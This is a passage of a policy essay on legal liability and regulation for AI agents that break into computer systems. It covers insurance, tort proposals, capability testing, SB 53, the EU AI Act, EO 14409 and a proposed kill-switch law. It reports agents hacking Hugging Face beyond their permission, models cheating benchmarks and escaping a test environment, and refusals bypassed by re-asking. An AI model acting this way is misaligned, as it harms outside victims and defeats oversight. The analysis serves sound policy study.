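Contracts can move a loss from one company in the chain to another. A provider's terms often cap what it will pay a business customer and may require the customer to cover claims that arise from misuse. These terms do not bind a stranger whose computers the agent enters. That stranger can sue whichever company looks most responsible and leave the companies to divide the loss among themselves. In California, a defendant who is partly at fault may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses and then seek contributions from the others at fault.

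After its model hacked a company, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that was testing the model, according to Independent Tribune. Meta might recover money from Irregular under their contract, but this would not necessarily protect Meta from liability to the company that was hacked.

Hugging Face may have a contract claim that a stranger would lack, because OpenAI was also its customer. Contract law usually does not require intent and routinely compensates for financial loss. The claim would depend on whether Hugging Face's terms covered what the agents did and whether those terms limited compensation.

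Insurance can pay a victim without anyone settling who was at fault. The insurer can then generally sue the responsible party in the victim's place, so a developer may face a suit even if the victim would prefer not to bring one. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are reviewing whether an autonomous agent fits their definitions of an attacker. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those adapting their policy wording. Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla AI offer separate cover for AI risks such as false outputs and poor performance.

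The company that runs the agent may not be insured against the harm the agent causes. Hinton repeats Erin Kenneally's 2025 question about whether a provider's network security policy would pay when customers sue over unauthorized access by the provider's own agents. A policy written for attacks on the insured company may not cover attacks that come from it. Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. A study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits found that the early losses mostly involved deepfakes and copyright disputes, and that companies deploying AI barely appeared (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*).

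Adequate insurance may not be available for the largest risks. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

### Proposals for new rules

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), assume that present AI systems lack human-like intentions. If liability depends on intention, a company could reduce its liability by replacing employees with software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold AI agents, and in practice the people and companies behind them, to objective standards. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

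Presuming an agent's intention would prevent long arguments about what it "wanted". This approach works much better for compensation than for criminal punishment, because a presumed intention is a poor reason to send somebody to prison. It does not determine which of several companies should pay. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the agent with a reasonable person or with other agents, which may notice things no person would and miss things any person would see.

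Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law and the economics of delegation. Someone who delegates work knows less than the agent about how it is done and must leave some decisions to the agent. With human agents, the usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts very quickly and for reasons people cannot readily interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and assign liability for them.

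Identifying marks and activity records would help a hacked company find out whose agent had attacked it. But criminals would have a strong incentive to remove the marks, and detailed records could expose users' private affairs. Agency law mainly governs the relationship between an agent and the person it serves, so it has less to offer third parties harmed by an agent unless courts extend vicarious liability to software.

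In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that negligence puts too little pressure on developers. Courts will struggle to identify the precaution a developer should have taken, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that exceeds its assets. Weil would treat training and deploying unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster the developer risked, and he supports compulsory insurance.

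Suppose an intrusion costs its victim $1 million and shows that the developer had run a one-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, which a court could add to the award. This calculation depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well. The added amount would also be a hundred times the actual loss, and the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Developers would also object that they pay for the harm their models do to strangers but receive only part of the benefit. Of these proposals, Weil's strict liability would help a company like Hugging Face most, provided it also covered financial loss.

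In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build agents that obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to break the law for whoever controls them. They think the law could place duties on agents without giving them rights.

The OpenAI agent that doubted its permission but carried on lacked only a firm disposition to stop, so giving agents that disposition might be useful. But the law on access is so unsettled that judges disagreed about a shopping assistant, and an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would refuse a lot of legitimate work. An agent that tries to obey the law can also break it if someone lies to it about having permission, as the spies lied to Claude.

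### Who would pay in the four test cases

| Case | Likely defendant | Ground | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only malware | Its author or operators | Hacking statutes | The victim may be unable to find them |
| Prompt-only malware | Host or model provider | Negligence after clear warnings | The requests may look ordinary, and a criminal misused the service |
| Directed agent | The person directing it | Hacking statutes | That person may be abroad or have no money |
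| Directed agent | Agent's provider | Negligence, if it ignored signs of the attack | Doubtful duty, and the rule on financial loss |
| Undirected intrusion in a developer's test | Developer | Negligence | The rule on financial loss |
| Undirected intrusion during a customer's task | Customer, agent's maker or model developer | Negligence | Each may lack the others' knowledge |
| Security-testing agent that strays | Customer or vendor | Negligence, and contract between the two | An outside victim has no contract |
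| Security-testing agent that a criminal misuses | The criminal, and perhaps a careless vendor | Hacking statutes for the criminal, negligence for the vendor | A free tool's author may have no control and little money |

Responsibility is hardest to divide when an agent, while doing a customer's task, breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. If a small accounting firm asks an agent to collect overdue invoices and the agent breaks into a client's server, the firm probably had no reason to expect it. The agent's maker could have restricted it to approved systems, and the model's developer may have seen similar behavior in tests. The maker is often the best first defendant, because it chose the tools and could have added the restriction at little expense. That changes if the maker had included the restriction and the firm switched it off.

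### Open weights

Because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published, a negligence claim would focus on what the developer knew at release and how carefully it had tested the model. Reasonable testing would include trying to remove the safeguards, since other people will predictably try to do so.

The victim would still have to show that publication made a difference. If an equally capable model was already available for download, the criminal could have used that one instead. PromptLock would be relatively easy to trace, because ESET identified its model as gpt-oss-20b. In other cases the attacker may have run a modified copy privately and left no record of which model it was.

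Someone who later modifies a model may be a better defendant than its original developer. Under AB 316, a person who removes a model's refusals has "modified" it and cannot argue in defense that the model acted autonomously, while the original developer can present evidence of that person's fault. But many modifiers are anonymous or have little money, so even a victim with good evidence may be unable to identify them or collect damages.

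The host matters too, because it can sometimes control the use of an open-weight model when the developer cannot. Alibaba could not withdraw the model that LameHug used, but Hugging Face, which hosted it, could close the account or revoke the credential. If a criminal runs the model on their own computer, as PromptLock's design allows, no host can stop it.

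## Intent or capability: which test suits general-purpose agents

Lawmakers can punish a person who commits a crime using a model downloaded and run at home, which usually requires proof of intent. They can also try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model beforehand, whatever its users intend. Intent is the better test for punishing people. Capability is more useful for deciding which companies should take precautions, but it doesn't determine what the precautions should be.

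### The argument for judging intent

Supporters of intent-based rules argue that the same capability can serve attack or defence, so a system's capability does not show whether anyone is doing wrong. They add that blame requires a guilty mind, and that capability-based rules burden innocent people. On this view, the law should act against people who intend harm rather than restrict the technology.

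There is good evidence that attackers and defenders want the same abilities. Anthropic gave selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 so that they could secure their software, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their experiences. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that models of this kind did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Dual use makes ability poor evidence of guilt, but it does not show that everyone should have the ability. Governments can restrict things that have good uses. Most countries license buyers of explosives, for example, even though quarries need them.

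The requirement of a guilty mind is a strong reason not to imprison an engineer whose model unexpectedly broke into another company. It is a much weaker reason not to regulate the engineer's employer, because many rules apply whether or not anyone is at fault. A regulator can order a carmaker to recall a car without accusing its designers of wrongdoing, and could order a laboratory to disconnect an agent on the same basis.

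The worry about innocent people is also well founded. The June 2026 export order led Anthropic to cut off all of its Fable 5 customers for 18 days because of what a few might do. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 White House proposal that asks Congress to prohibit penalties on AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. But the burden depends on what a rule requires. Customers lose a lot when a model is withdrawn, but hardly notice if its developer has to publish a safety plan. Intent-based rules also harm innocent parties, since a company hacked by an agent may have to bear its own costs if nobody intended the attack.

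### The argument for judging capability

Supporters of capability-based rules point to cases where intent is absent or impossible to prove. They argue that harm in these cases can happen faster than authorities can respond, and that only developers can act beforehand. They conclude that the law should regulate dangerous systems before anyone misuses them.

The 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that intent can be absent. A legislature could still address them by punishing recklessness about a break-in, without regulating models. Intent may also become easier to prove in some cases, because people who direct agents leave written instructions.

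Speed is a more serious problem. Claude's malicious package reached fifteen real systems within about an hour, faster than any prosecutor could act. Some attackers also live in countries that will never extradite them. If a model is restricted in response, a criminal who cannot get it may use another. In that case, the restriction delays the attack, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

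Developers can test a model before release, which neither the police nor the eventual victims can do. But other parties can also prevent harm. A business can keep its passwords away from an agent, a host can suspend an account, and a software company can fix the flaw an attacker would have used. These parties often know more than the developer about the situation. For example, a developer who sees a request to break into a server may be unable to tell whether the customer owns it.

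### Measuring dangerous ability

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and had not caused a catastrophe. To settle the matter, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to write exploits, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

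The sceptics had reasons for their view. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, though harder tests later separated them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, especially in attacks with many steps.

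It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at *finding* flaws, because no public test of that skill was hard enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations disclosed. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect people searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools the maintainers already had.

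An official who had to decide in April whether Mythos Preview crossed a legal threshold could therefore have reached different answers depending on the model version, the skill measured and the test used. The highest achievable score on a test can also be uncertain. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so a statute that set its threshold at 75 percent might never apply to any model.

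Models also cheat on tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for ExploitGym's solutions at Hugging Face. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, got out of a test environment to find answers online. A score obtained this way does not measure the intended skill, but a model that can steal the answers clearly has a capability that worries regulators.

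Officials then have to interpret the result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers British and American government tests of Kimi K3, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model started with access to a deliberately vulnerable network and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even a one-in-ten success rate can matter, because a criminal can try again. AISI estimated in another study that a full-length attempt by a different open-weights model, GLM-5.2, cost about $46. However, AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to throw the attacker out, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

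These measurements are good enough for identifying which models need close attention, but too uncertain for deciding whether someone is guilty of a crime.

### Removing an ability or delaying its spread

If developers could remove hacking ability without damaging the rest of a model, capability rules would be much easier to justify. Moonshot tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

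Moonshot's data cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks, more than twice the earlier Kimi K3's 33.3 percent. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently did not depend on the data Moonshot removed. It probably came from better general programming, though the company may also have missed some of the relevant data. An attacker who wants a more capable model can train the released one further or use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

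Developers can instead leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. This works better when the developer also runs the model, because the developer can then add filters, watch for misuse and ban customers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. They may not need to, since when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

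Restrictions on closed models therefore work only until open ones catch up. In the same July 2026 study, AISI estimated that leading open-weights models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October 16, 2026. The organizations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap grew again between July and October. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

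*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, concludes that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That may be true in the long run, but half a year is useful if companies spend it repairing their software and getting the repairs to users. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

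A national restriction can also fail to reach foreign developers. The open models in these studies came from Chinese laboratories, which are not bound by American rules for American developers. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, but neither government could have ordered the company to keep them private. China's proposed thresholds in Announcement No. 48 might eventually give the Chinese government that power.

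### Laws that use capability to assign duties

A lawmaker can accept an imprecise measure of capability if crossing the threshold only creates duties. Laws in California, New York and the European Union use training compute to identify the most advanced models, but they do not make training one an offence.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
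| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
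| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission gained the power to fine on August 2, 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A threshold based on classified hacking tests | Voluntary review before release | None for developers that stay out | In effect |
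| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million a year from AI, and generally $100 million in computing for the model | Keep the ability to shut the model down, report serious incidents, obey shutdown orders | $2 million a day for lacking the switch, $20 million a day for disobeying an order | A bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behavior, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control, but no person has to intend it. The state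 attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, even if nobody has suffered harm.

One weakness is that each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

OpenAI's July intrusion shows another gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hacked server is neither. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to produce that behavior. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to evade OpenAI's controls, so a prosecutor could argue that this category applied.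 Listing unauthorized access to another organization's computers as a reportable incident would be simpler.

New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. They kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The March 2026 White House proposal would have Congress override state regulation of AI development, which could affect both statutes.

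In Europe, the AI Act creates the binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four specified risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. They must file an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. A developer can argue to the European Commission that a model above the Act's compute threshold lacks the dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

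That flexibility improves on a fixed number, but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the European rules may not cover the most important part of that incident.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses intent and capability in separate sections. It bases the prosecution of AI-assisted hacking on existing statutes, including those on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, so prosecutors must still prove whatever intent those statutes require.

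The order's section on models uses capability to determine which ones it covers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the secret tests of hacking skill to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the models, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

A developer that declines the review breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It compares the covered models to dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors, but export controls on those goods are mandatory.

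Other critics think the scheme is mandatory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system. Its evidence is that the administration first forced Fable offline and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The legal publication Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order alone, because the order invokes no statute that authorizes licensing.

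Officials finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but not the procedure. A company that fears an export order if it refuses to take part should at least be able to read the terms.

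### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability in an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

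*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists events that could justify an order, including at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model that tries to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, and other losses of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would determine exactly which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill has the same January deadline as the Hawley and Murphy bill.

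Developers of large models have to build a shutdown switch, and the government can use it only when a model behaves badly. This is sensible because a large model that behaves well would stay online. It also avoids arguments about intent, since a model can evade a shutdown without any person wanting it to.

A shutdown order would have come too late in July because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until a week after the attack ended. A shutdown switch is useful only if somebody is watching the model and knows when to use it. It also cannot stop copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

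### Vetted access for security professionals

Developers can restrict a model to people who have a good reason to use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access program. The developer decides whether to restrict a model based on its capability, and then chooses customers based on their identity and purpose. A customer who breaks the conditions normally loses access, even if they have committed no crime.

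Vetted access suits hacking tools better than a complete ban because defenders keep most of the benefit. It also gives the developer a list of customers and a chance to notice suspicious activity. But the developer has to check applicants' claims. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to work for security firms, and a determined intelligence service could create a real company with a convincing website.

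A fairer objection is that developers tend to choose partners they already know. IAPS describes the original Glasswing participants as a few major technology companies, but small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software may need just as much help. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this problem by directing officials to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Someone still has to decide who is trustworthy, and a private company making that decision may have commercial reasons to favor certain customers.

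### Judging how people run the system

A third kind of rule depends on the conduct of whoever runs the agent, specifically whether they tested it, kept it contained, monitored it and reported what went wrong. SB 53 and the European code already contain duties of this kind, but only for developers of very large models.

Conduct rules fit the 2026 intrusions well because Anthropic had not properly checked its network and OpenAI had left out monitoring that it used in other work. A regulator could require live monitoring and an independent check of the network whenever a company tests a model's hacking ability with safeguards switched off. An inspector can verify both without deciding what anyone intended or exactly how capable the model is.

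Negligence law also examines conduct, but only after somebody has suffered a loss that the law compensates. A regulator could act after a near miss, if it learned of one. For instance, it could have investigated OpenAI in early July, when agents had taken control of an internal service but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and calls for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate.

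The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, the president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a pact that includes independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On December 3, they set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which names the six companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The pact covers the right subjects, but it is not binding.

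The main objection to conduct rules is that nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. A detailed checklist could be out of date within months, and a vague duty encourages companies to produce documents instead of making their systems safer. Outside auditors help if they can inspect the systems and report the problems they find. Some basic precautions are already clear, such as checking that a machine meant to be isolated really is.

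Conduct rules also need a criterion for when they apply, so that a small accounting firm doesn't have to audit the agent that sends its invoices. The usual criterion is training compute, but for hacking tests the activity itself would be a better one. Anyone who deliberately removes an agent's safeguards and tells it to attack something has chosen to do dangerous work, even if the model is small.

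### Which basis suits which case

An intent test works best for prompt-only malware. LameHug's operators meant to spy, and having a model write the commands makes little difference to their guilt. Capability rules would hardly have affected them, because a modest open model could produce such simple commands. A conduct rule could require a host to respond to reports of stolen credentials, but it would not cover malware running on the criminal's own machine.

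The law needs two tests for a directed agent. It should judge the attacker by intent. The provider usually has no criminal intent, so the law should judge it by how it monitored its service and what it did once it noticed the attack. Capability can justify stricter monitoring for the strongest models. Vetted access may keep out ordinary criminals, but it will be less effective against a patient foreign intelligence service.

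Undirected intrusions are the strongest case for conduct rules. Intent is missing, and a capability threshold would identify OpenAI and Anthropic as companies to watch without making their tests safer. The break-ins happened because of poor containment and monitoring, which the companies could have improved.

A small customer may not know what precautions to take to keep its agent from breaking into somebody else's system, so most of the duties should fall on the company that designed the agent. These should include a duty to record when a customer removes the agent's limits. The customer would be responsible for removing them, but not for understanding how the model works.

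A capability rule suits security-testing agents least, because a product that could not attack anything would be useless. Purpose tests already protect honest vendors. The remaining risks are that an agent attacks systems outside its agreed targets or that a customer lies about owning those targets. A rule could require vendors to verify ownership and technically block the agent from attacking anything else. This would work for hosted products, but the developer of a free tool like Strix cannot check who downloads it, and users can remove the block by editing the code.
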